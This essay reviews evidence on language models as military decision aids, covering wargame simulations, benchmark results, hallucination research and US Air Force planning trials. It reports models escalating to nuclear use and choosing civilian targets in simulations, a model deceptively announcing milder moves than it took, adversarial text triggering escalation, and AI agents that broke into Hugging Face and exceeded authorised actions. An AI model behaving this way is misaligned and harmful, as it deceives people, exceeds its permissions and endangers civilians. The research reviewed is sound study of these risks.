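Squishy Computer's newsletter essay *LLMs for theory-building* suggests that induction can imitate abduction by producing many candidate answers until one passes a check. This works well in programming, where software can test an answer at once. A staff trying to explain an empty road cannot test its explanations that quickly. Sending another drone takes time and may reveal what interests the staff, and some explanations prove right or wrong only after the strike.

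Hunter and Bowen consider undecidability the biggest obstacle for AI. A problem is undecidable if no general procedure can solve every case of it, and they cite a proof involving the card game Magic: The Gathering. War is surely no simpler than a card game. But human generals can't solve undecidable problems either, so this argument doesn't show that they have an advantage over machines.

Their evidence from the board game Go is more troubling. Programs had been beating the world's best players for years when, in 2023, an amateur beat a leading program in almost every game. He used a slow encirclement that a competent human opponent would probably have noticed. Other software had found the tactic by searching for weaknesses, and an enemy at war would search for them too.

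Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument depends less on the type of logic a machine uses. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, where judgement means deciding why a prediction matters, given one's goals and values. Software might predict a 70 per cent chance that a convoy carries ammunition rather than refugees, but somebody must still decide whether 70 per cent is enough to act on.

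This argument doesn't depend on AI being bad at prediction. Better models may even strengthen it, because a staff that receives more predictions has to decide more often what they are worth. In comments published by Georgia Tech, Lindsay left open whether machines could eventually take over some parts of judgement too. Data is the other weak point. In 2020 a program beat a US F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, but Hunter and Bowen note that Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt the result's value as evidence. The program had adapted to complex threats, and a simpler one fooled it.

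### Scope, data and the person at the screen

Probasco and colleagues turn these worries into questions that a commander can ask about a particular system, starting with its scope, meaning what it should and should not do. A tool that works out which ground a sniper can see from a given point has a clear scope, and testers can compare its answers with the terrain. A chatbot that its makers present as an all-purpose "battle buddy" has no such limits, and users are likely to give it tasks that nobody has tested. Distribution shift also limits scope, so a model that learned to recognise flooded buildings in Houston may not work in Germany.

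Critics also ask whether the data supports the system's conclusions. Weather forecasters have huge records and well-understood physical laws, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. People trying to predict uprisings have at most a few hundred past cases and no physical laws to fill the gaps. Simulated data can help with missiles, because engineers understand the mechanics and can test the simulation, but it is much less useful for political unrest.

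The wording of the output also affects how users interpret it. A system could display a forecast, such as "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs. Probasco and colleagues prefer the second wording, which prompts the user to ask how many cases there were and whether this one resembles them.

Some uncertainty would remain even for a perfect analyst. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still can't predict the next toss. An enemy's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way, so critics shouldn't count every wrong prediction as a failure of understanding.

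Probasco and colleagues don't think these weaknesses rule out decision support, and the inference objection hardly applies to narrow tasks. The sniper tool, for example, relies on geometry and doesn't have to infer what the enemy wants. However, staff often use a narrow tool's output in a much broader decision. A classifier may correctly label a vehicle as a military truck but give no reason why it is parked outside a hospital.

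### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although his screens correctly displayed what the computer had concluded from its satellite data. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The computer was wrong in this case, unlike on the Vincennes, where a frightened crew overlooked correct data.

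Petrov explained his thinking to David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, because they would do little damage and the other side could fire back with almost everything it had. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar showed no attack. He described a funny feeling in his gut and admitted that he had not been certain.

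Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows what his background knowledge added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he thought an attack and a fault equally likely before he counted the missiles. Suppose also that a real first strike would begin with only five missiles 1 per cent of the time, while a fault would produce that number 20 per cent of the time. Then

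odds of an attack = 1 × (0.01 / 0.20) = 1 to 20,

which is a probability of just under 5 per cent.

The conclusion depends mostly on the 1 per cent figure, which Petrov couldn't have got by counting past cases, since there had never been a nuclear first strike on a nuclear power. He got it from knowing that such a strike is meant to destroy the enemy's missiles before they can take off, which takes hundreds of warheads. Understanding here meant knowing what the evidence of a real attack should look like and seeing that this evidence didn't match.

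A current language model would very probably make Petrov's argument if someone described the alarm to it. That would prove little, because his story appears in many books and articles. A better test would use invented crises with the same structure but different details, such as a supposed invasion that begins with two patrol boats. The model should question the alarm without any hint that it might be false.

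Some test cases should also come in pairs that differ by one fact, which makes the small attack sensible in the second case. Five missiles might be enough if they were heading for the one bunker where the whole leadership was meeting. A model that has only learned that few missiles mean a false alarm will miss the difference. Chess testers already use similar methods. A blog post on the chess site Lichess describes a test that changes positions in ways that should leave the evaluation the same. The test also includes impossible positions, such as one with both kings in check, which a model should refuse to evaluate.

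A fair test must also penalise unjustified doubt, since a model that dismissed every alarm would have been right in 1983 but disastrously wrong in 1941. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft approaching. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler knew that US bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to Pearl Harbor. Much like Petrov, Tyler used background knowledge to explain away a warning, but he was wrong. As supporters of AI say, people misunderstand too, and Petrov is famous partly because his guess turned out to be right.

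The software around a model also affects how useful its understanding is. Petrov could pick up a telephone and contradict his computer, but a model that turns sensor alerts into one-line summaries can't usefully report uncertainty unless its designers provide a way to do so.

### New problems and invented facts

Supporters say that if a machine handles new situations well, it doesn't matter whether it really understands them. The philosopher John Searle rejected this view in 1980 with his Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language. A commander doesn't need to settle that dispute, but does need to know whether an AI system still answers correctly when someone asks a question its designers did not foresee.

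Models improved greatly on one test of this during 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an AI has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. When the benchmark appeared in March, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard testing software (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). It scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, calls this a "meaningful step change".

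This result is evidence against the strongest form of the inference objection, that AI can only extend old patterns, because the system worked out the rules of games it had never seen. It is weaker evidence about how AI would handle deception. An enemy changes its behaviour to mislead, while the rules of these games don't change to trick the player. The player can also learn by trying things out, but a military staff can't bomb a building just to find out what was in it.

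The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent also shows how much the software around a model affects the results. A headquarters buys a complete product, and a test of the model alone may not predict how that product performs.

Judging a system by its performance is harder when good advice looks bad. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), which discusses military decisions based on AI that nobody can explain, opens with Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg. Grant took his army deep into enemy territory without a secure supply line, against General Sherman's advice, and won. A commander who can't follow an AI's reasoning can judge it only by its record, and wars provide few comparable cases for building one.

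A separate problem is that language models invent facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues, traces this partly to the way developers score models. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model can score better by guessing. OpenAI reported that on one set of factual questions, its model o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75 per cent wrong. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half of the questions and got 26 per cent of the full set wrong, although it also got slightly fewer right. Both models date from 2025, and the questions were harder than most that users ask.

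These figures bear only indirectly on the concepts objection, because a person can understand radar and still misremember a frequency. They matter more for the guarantee objection, because even a lower rate of invention is above zero. They also suggest that armed forces should measure how often a model answers "I don't know", since an analyst who says they can't identify a building does less harm than one who guesses.

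### Why a good average is not a guarantee

Lamparth's example of a rule that needs a guarantee is "Never harm unarmed combatants". High average skill doesn't provide one. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time and makes 100 independent decisions, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

63 out of every 100 such batches will contain at least one error. For a 99 per cent chance of an error-free batch, the system would have to be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

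Copies of one model share many of their errors, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose a hundred headquarters each make one decision using a copy with a 1 per cent chance of error. If the errors were independent, the chance that all hundred decisions were correct would be 37 per cent. In the extreme case where the copies all succeed or fail together, that chance rises to 99 per cent, but in the remaining 1 per cent of cases all hundred decisions are wrong. The average is one error per hundred decisions either way. An army can recover from an isolated mistake more easily than from the same mistake everywhere, particularly if the enemy knows how to cause it.

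Taking a majority vote among such copies doesn't reduce errors either. If three analysts are each right 99 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, but three equally accurate copies that share all their errors will be wrong 100 times in 10,000.

These calculations all assume that nobody is choosing the inputs. Lamparth writes that a few words of meaningless text could be enough to make a model trained for pacifism escalate a conflict. He sees this vulnerability as a sign that models don't understand meaning. That is debatable, since people fall for optical illusions involving objects they understand well. The vulnerability is stronger evidence that training can't guarantee how a model will behave. Once an enemy has found an input that works, a system's average score on ordinary cases offers little protection.

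Developers can still reduce failures a great deal. After its AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its users have authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The company's own test therefore shows a large improvement, but a result with no failures only sets an upper limit on the likely failure rate. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent trials without a failure.

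Supporters can use ordinary software to guarantee compliance with some rules. A chess program can reject every illegal move that a language model proposes, so none reaches the board. Similarly, a program can block any strike whose coordinates fall inside an area on the no-strike list, because it can check coordinates exactly. It cannot check "Never harm unarmed combatants" as exactly, because someone must first recognise who is unarmed. And if a school is missing from the no-strike list, the program will allow a strike on it even when working as designed.

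### What remains of the objections

The concepts objection has weakened the most since 2024. The failure in Lamparth's chess example was common then but is now rare in the best models. Hunter and Bowen's claim that more data and computing power can't solve the problem also looks too strong after ARC-AGI-3. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument has held up better, because a more capable model still depends on data that an enemy tries to corrupt, and its users still have to decide what they want and which risks they will accept.

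Better scores don't answer the guarantee objection. But the objection alone doesn't support Lamparth's conclusion that states should postpone all use of language models in military decisions, because the harm from an error varies so much between tasks. A model that summarises maintenance reports can make a mistake every week without much harm if mechanics inspect the aircraft anyway, but a single false alarm from a model used to warn a duty officer of incoming missiles could start a war.

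## Simulations in which language models make the decisions

Researchers give a language model the role of a national leader or an adviser, describe a crisis and record what it chooses. This lets them study how the model responds to a false alarm, or to a rival who keeps escalating, without endangering anyone. Much of the evidence that language models tend to escalate comes from these simulations. The simulations also test the claim about objectivity more directly than a real operation could, because researchers can rerun the same crisis with one sentence of the briefing changed.

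### The first wargames

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, copies of a single model played eight invented nations and chose from a fixed list of actions each turn. The team tested five models. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern. This unpredictability is worse for a military staff than steady aggression, which people could learn to allow for.

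That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), co-written by the Lamparth whose Carnegie Council essay set out the dispute, compared people with language models in the same wargame. In 21 teams, 107 national security experts played advisers to the US President. An American carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and the teams recommended rules for opening fire, including rules for a new AI weapon. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the game separately, in 80 games per experiment, with one model simulating a whole team's discussion. A later version of the paper has 214 experts, but the figures here come from the first 107.

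Each game offered 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 13 of these actions, and the same was true of GPT-4 for 8 of them. But with only 21 human teams, the comparison could easily miss moderate differences. In the first move, the models tended to escalate more than the experts did; GPT-3.5, for example, more often let the AI weapon fire on its own. The second move showed no clear pattern.

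One model in this study became more likely to open fire when given a list of priorities that began with protecting American lives. The list gave the President's three priorities in order of importance, which were to protect the lives of US service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Lamparth and colleagues ran the models with and without this list. With it, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels about 0.17 times more per game, or in roughly one extra game out of six (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.28). GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it chose two options for holding fire less often.

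This does not show which of the three priorities had the effect, because the models received them together. The order may matter. If American lives come first and the crisis comes third, firing before the other side can is a defensible interpretation of the list, and some officers might share it. But the two models responded to the list differently, and a commander who wrote one like it would not know in advance how the software would respond.

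Members of the simulated teams also made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that players should disagree more. Teams of "pacifists" and teams of "aggressive sociopaths" did not differ significantly in their choices. A commander who asked one of these models to simulate a staff debate would have got much the same opinion from every participant.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

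In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested much newer models than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more warheads and the other had a much bigger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

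On each turn, a model assesses the situation and its own judgement, predicts the opponent's next move, then announces an intention and chooses an action, which need not match the intention. Both sides move at the same time. The model picks its action from 30 verbal descriptions that range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gives each description a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models don't see. Once a model chooses an action in the nuclear range, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident raises the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident learns that the escalation was accidental.

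| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In 76 per cent of games, models made threats against cities or of a full strategic strike. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

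The 95 per cent figure counts every game in which a side reached a value of 450, the level of a limited nuclear strike. But two of the options above that level, at 850 and 950, are described as threats, so a model that jumped straight to one of them would apparently count as having used nuclear weapons even though it had detonated none. Accidents also raised some of the totals. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice, though those choices were already a final nuclear warning and a campaign of multiple tactical strikes. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

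### Skill and misjudgement in the models' reasoning

The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it competent. One scenario resembles the alarm Petrov faced in 1983. The briefing warns that the enemy may launch within hours and says that whoever strikes first will survive. Against Gemini, Claude noted that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it was trying to prevent. It moved its forces back to their starting positions and later won. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2 in the same scenario, launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. The two models responded in opposite ways to much the same alarm, although their circumstances differed. Claude's briefing rated the reliability of the intelligence, which was help Petrov did not have, and Gemini's opponent had just announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row.

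Claude was also good at deception. At low levels of conflict it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, which gave opponents reason to believe it. Once the conflict became nuclear, most of its actions were harsher than it had announced. Its opponents did not adapt, although the record of earlier turns showed this pattern.

The figures probably overstate how well the models forecast their opponents' moves. Claude's predictions missed the opponent's actual move by 85 points on average, and Payne counts 66 per cent of them as exact because they fell within 50 points. But all the conventional military options lie between 40 and 100, so a prediction of large exercises (40) would count as exact even if the enemy launched a full-scale assault (80), which intelligence work would treat as a mistake.

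The worst misjudgements came near deadlines. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false warnings might hide a real strike, but still predicted that no strike would come. The models described the danger but left it out of their forecasts, an error people also make.

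The models handled accidents badly. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to tell the other side when an escalation had been unintended, but none did. Opposing models attributed the escalation to the other leader's character. In a real crisis, a staff that relied on such an assessment could respond to a malfunction as if it were an attack.

It is uncertain how far the models' written reasoning explains their choices. In Payne's design the reasoning could influence the decision, because a model writes its assessment first and then receives it as part of the input for the decision. But in the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its losing position accurately and changed nothing. Some of the "personality" also came from the instructions. Gemini called its unpredictability a deliberate tool, and the profile of one of the two leaders describes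 him as unpredictable and dramatic. Payne replies that each model's style stayed the same whichever leader it played. This supports his comparison between models, but it is weaker evidence that any of them would behave this way under calmer instructions.

### What the game rewards

The rules favour escalation. After each turn, the side that chose the higher step on the escalation ladder takes territory from the other in proportion to the gap between their choices, and a lead of five points wins the game. Combat wears down both armies, but civilian deaths and ruined cities don't affect the score. The scenarios also encourage escalation. The briefing about an imminent attack includes the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." In another scenario, defeat means the imprisonment or execution of the country's leaders.

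A model that understands such a game well will escalate to win it. GPT-5.2 held back in the games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it reached the level of nuclear use in every game and won six out of eight. Supporters of AI could reasonably call this good play. Gallitelli found the same gap in COA-GPT's scoring.

Payne attributes GPT-5.2's change to the deadlines, but he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. The games with deadlines include the imminent attack and the threatened overthrow of the government, while those without involve alliances and declining powers. GPT-5.2 may have responded to the deadlines, to the higher stakes or to both. Running the alliance scenario with a deadline and the attack scenario without one would be a simple check.

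### Calm software and frightening words

Supporters hope that a machine without fear will judge better than a frightened officer. Payne suggests that in nuclear crises the lack of fear may be part of the problem, since fear of nuclear war helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He adds that people have faced few severe nuclear crises, and that human restraint might also fail under enough pressure.

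Pressure can change a model's choices even if the model doesn't feel it. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale in the games with deadlines. Jensen and colleagues found much smaller effects when they added sentences to otherwise identical crises, telling eight models that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The added sentences made three models choose nuclear threats or nuclear use 4 to 8 percentage points more often and had no significant effect on the other five.

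The language in which a model reasons can affect its decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision as advisers to a nuclear-armed state whose opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. Launching always wins, and the prompt never mentions civilians or morality. When the state was already certain to win without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

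Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and in 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. The instruction to reason at length in English alone raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent, although a staff officer might add such an instruction hoping for more careful advice.

In the original English runs, Claude sometimes brought up moral considerations unprompted. It launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it did so and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, so this finding is tentative and needs further research. It is consistent with the language effect. Models learn from what people have written, including their horror of nuclear weapons, and the wording of a request affects how much of it reaches the answer. Software without emotions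 can therefore still react to emotional language, and if a commander writes a prompt in a panic, the answer may reflect that panic.

### The same question, asked again

Consistency is the easiest part of the case for objectivity to test, because researchers only have to repeat the question. Shrivastava and colleagues did this in 2024 with a military crisis, letting five models answer in their own words. Such answers are hard to count, because two of them can recommend the same blockade in different sentences. The team therefore used a measure based on BERTScore, which turns text into lists of numbers that reflect meaning, as the Brazilian retrieval system does, but word by word. It then matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other answer and averages the similarities. A lower average means higher inconsistency. Differences in wording have little effect on such a measure, but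 it can miss a single "not" that reverses an order.

When Shrivastava and colleagues posed the same crisis to five language models more than once, all five gave answers that differed in meaning, and some of the plans had little in common. Part of this variation comes from the randomness with which models normally pick each word, which armed forces can reduce by lowering a setting called temperature. But the answers still changed when the researchers set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the answers more than the randomness did. Two officers who describe the same situation in their own words might therefore get different advice, even from a system that always gives the same reply to the same text.

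Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead of free text. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. The team varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave every prompt to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

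The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 72 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 25 per cent. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

A figure of 43 per cent sounds close to guessing, but five identical answers in a row is a strict test. Suppose a model gave its favourite answer 84.5 per cent of the time on every prompt. The chance of getting that answer five times would be

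0.845^5 ≈ 0.43.

The same model would give the favourite answer at least four times on about 83 per cent of prompts. In the actual data, at least four answers agreed on only 67 per cent. So the models are nearly consistent on many prompts and highly inconsistent on others, and an officer who asks only once can't tell which kind of prompt it was. Asking five times is easy with software, and a split vote would at least show the officer that the model has no stable answer.

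A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, although in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. DeepSeek made 78 per cent of its nuclear choices on prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

These results contradict the simple claim that software treats like cases alike, but they do not show that people are more consistent. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, and the insurance underwriters in *Noise* also differed widely on identical cases. Nobody has yet compared people and language models on the same crisis questions.

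### Countries and civilians

Asking a language model the same question again doesn't correct systematic bias, which *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares to a butcher's thumb on the scale.

Before the nuclear study, CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) had already found that models differed widely in their recommendations, which also depended on which country was acting. In the nuclear benchmark, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use across the eight models was 31 per cent when North Korea was deciding, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, in an otherwise identical scenario. France was close to Russia, and China was just below Britain, so the ranking doesn't separate Western countries from the others.

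Whether these differences are bias depends on what the right answer is. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and China has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which the models often mentioned when they advised China. A good adviser would take these policies into account, so Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias. But the differences become a problem if an American staff uses a model to predict what North Korea will do. A model that exaggerates North Korea's readiness to use nuclear weapons would give the staff a reason to strike first, and no one can measure the exaggeration because North Korea has never used nuclear weapons against anyone.

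The choice of model also matters. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 chose nuclear options in 8 per cent of its escalation answers and GLM-4.7 in 23 per cent, though both come from Chinese developers. A buyer cannot rely on one overall score either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in crises and never chose nuclear use, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The fixed answer options may explain part of this result. When the researchers added "None of the above" in a small check, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, each time to propose cooperation with conditions. Scale AI, which sells language models to the military, carried out the study with CSIS, but the team has published its scenarios and answers for others to check.

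Errors are easier to define when a model attacks civilians. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute measured such attacks in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for states in 90 simulated conflicts, set in three regions of the world. The civilian target rate tracks attacks on civilian objects. These attacks break the principle of distinction, the rule in the laws of war that attackers must tell military targets from civilian ones. A separate rate covers dual-use targets, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Two further measures give the average and highest simulated values for civilian casualties that a model would accept.

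All three models chose civilian targets, breaking a rule that every officer is supposed to know. Their breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones, so a short test would have made the models look safer than they were over a whole conflict. Drinkall tested ordinary commercial versions and does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. His study had no human players, so it does not show whether officers in the same game would have broken the rule less often.

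### What AI wargames can prove

Payne's results produced headlines about bloodthirsty machines. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an essay in War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to how people have interpreted those results. In their view, a wargame is a method for studying human judgement. Players draw on their careers and habits and fear the consequences of their choices, and the discussion afterwards shows why they decided as they did. Games between models, they argue, produce data about the models but little evidence of how a nuclear crisis between human leaders would develop.

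Panda and Reddie also think the escalation is unsurprising. Language models have been trained on the classic works on nuclear strategy, which are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials discuss their doubts in private. Far less has been written about how to accept defeat. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible but unproven. It would explain why the models in Payne's games left the options to concede unused, but it fits less well with GPT-5.2's long periods of restraint, which Payne tentatively attributes to training on human ratings.

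League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offer a different explanation in the same magazine. They had models play two nuclear states with an old border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times. The players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

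Their suspicion that the game matters more than the model gets some support from GPT-5.2, which appears in three of the newer studies.

| Study | Situation | Measure | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Two nuclear states, up to 40 turns | Games reaching the level of nuclear use | 17% |
| Payne, deadline | Two nuclear states, 12 to 20 turns | Games reaching the level of nuclear use | 100% |
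| Touchent | One decision, no possible retaliation | Runs ending in a launch | 93–100% |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five options | Answers choosing nuclear use | under 2% |

The studies use different measures, and a long game gives a model many more chances to escalate than a single question does. Still, GPT-5.2 does not have a single rate of nuclear use. Touchent tells the model that its leaders expect it to win and that a launch guarantees victory, while Jensen and colleagues ask for a recommendation and set no score to maximise. A headquarters that gives a model a goal such as "defeat the enemy's air defences by Friday" is closer to Touchent's setup.

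Panda and Reddie's objection is therefore right about crises between people, but the simulations are still relevant to decision support because a government that plans to take advice from a model needs data about that model. The simulations leave out the staff, who might reject a model's proposal, soften it or accept it without much thought. League and Dawson want wargames to include mixed teams of people and software because they expect the two to make future decisions together.

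They propose running a smaller experiment first, with one version of one model and one crisis, to find out what causes the escalation. In half the runs the model would choose from a menu of moves, and in the other half it would write its own. Within each half, the model would either set its own goal or be given one. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs.

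## Experiments and exercises with people who use AI advice

Mixed teams of people and software already take part in military exercises. The US Air Force has published a good deal about its own series, DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, solve simulated problems, and the Air Force compares their work with the output of new software. The results are the strongest public evidence that AI can make military planning faster and better.

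### The Air Force's planning trials

A DASH trial lasts about two weeks and takes place in unclassified offices in Las Vegas. Several companies and a team of Air Force programmers each write a tool for one narrow task and revise it as the battle managers comment on it.

In the first trial, in April 2025, the tools had to work out whether attacking, rescuing or resupplying something in the battlespace was possible, permissible and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article for the Air Force's public affairs service, reports that battle managers worked through one scenario without help and then a similar one with the tools. With the tools, the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its error rate was about the same as people's. Some of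 the improvement may have come from practice, because everybody used the tools second. Giving half the teams the tools first would have shown how much practice contributed.

The second trial, in July 2025, involved choosing a weapon for each target. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds, Major General Robert Claude told reporters, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those figures, the software was about 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, said it was sixteen times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He did not define his figure, but it must measure something different from Claude's.

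Ohlund also said that two companies' tools had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is around 300 per problem, and a battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a user would look at only the top few, and the quality of the ranking matters much more than the number of solutions.

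Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor, which the software had chosen without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this take more expertise to catch than blatant ones. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90, though the higher figure is a projection rather than a test result.

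In the third trial, in September 2025, the tools had to write whole courses of action. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that they took less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

| Trial | Task | People alone | Software or assisted teams | Reported accuracy |
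|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Find possible actions | Baseline run | Assisted teams decided seven times faster | Software errors on par with people's |
| July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Software on par with people; one tool about 70% valid |
| September 2025 | Write courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48% valid; best tool 97% |

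### What lies behind 97 and 48 per cent

Ohlund himself listed reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training. Most of the battle managers knew air operations but had an hour to plan across land, sea, space and cyberspace as well. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The battle managers also had to work without their usual classified networks and data.

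Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents. People forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best tools kept everything. This supports one part of the case for objectivity, since the organisers deliberately put people under stress that had no effect on the software. But the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form its software could use, so its programmers had done part of the work in advance. Richards and Arrington (2026) make the same qualification in *The Machine Staff*, but still conclude that, once people have prepared a problem, software can produce usable options fast enough to change how armies staff their headquarters.

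The comparison is also between the best tool and typical people. Seven teams built tools, and the Air Force published no average for them. If the other six had each scored 60 per cent, the average would be 65 per cent, still above 48 but far below 97. Supporters can fairly reply that an air force would buy only the best tool. But the winner of a single contest usually owes something to luck, and a second contest with new problems would show how much.

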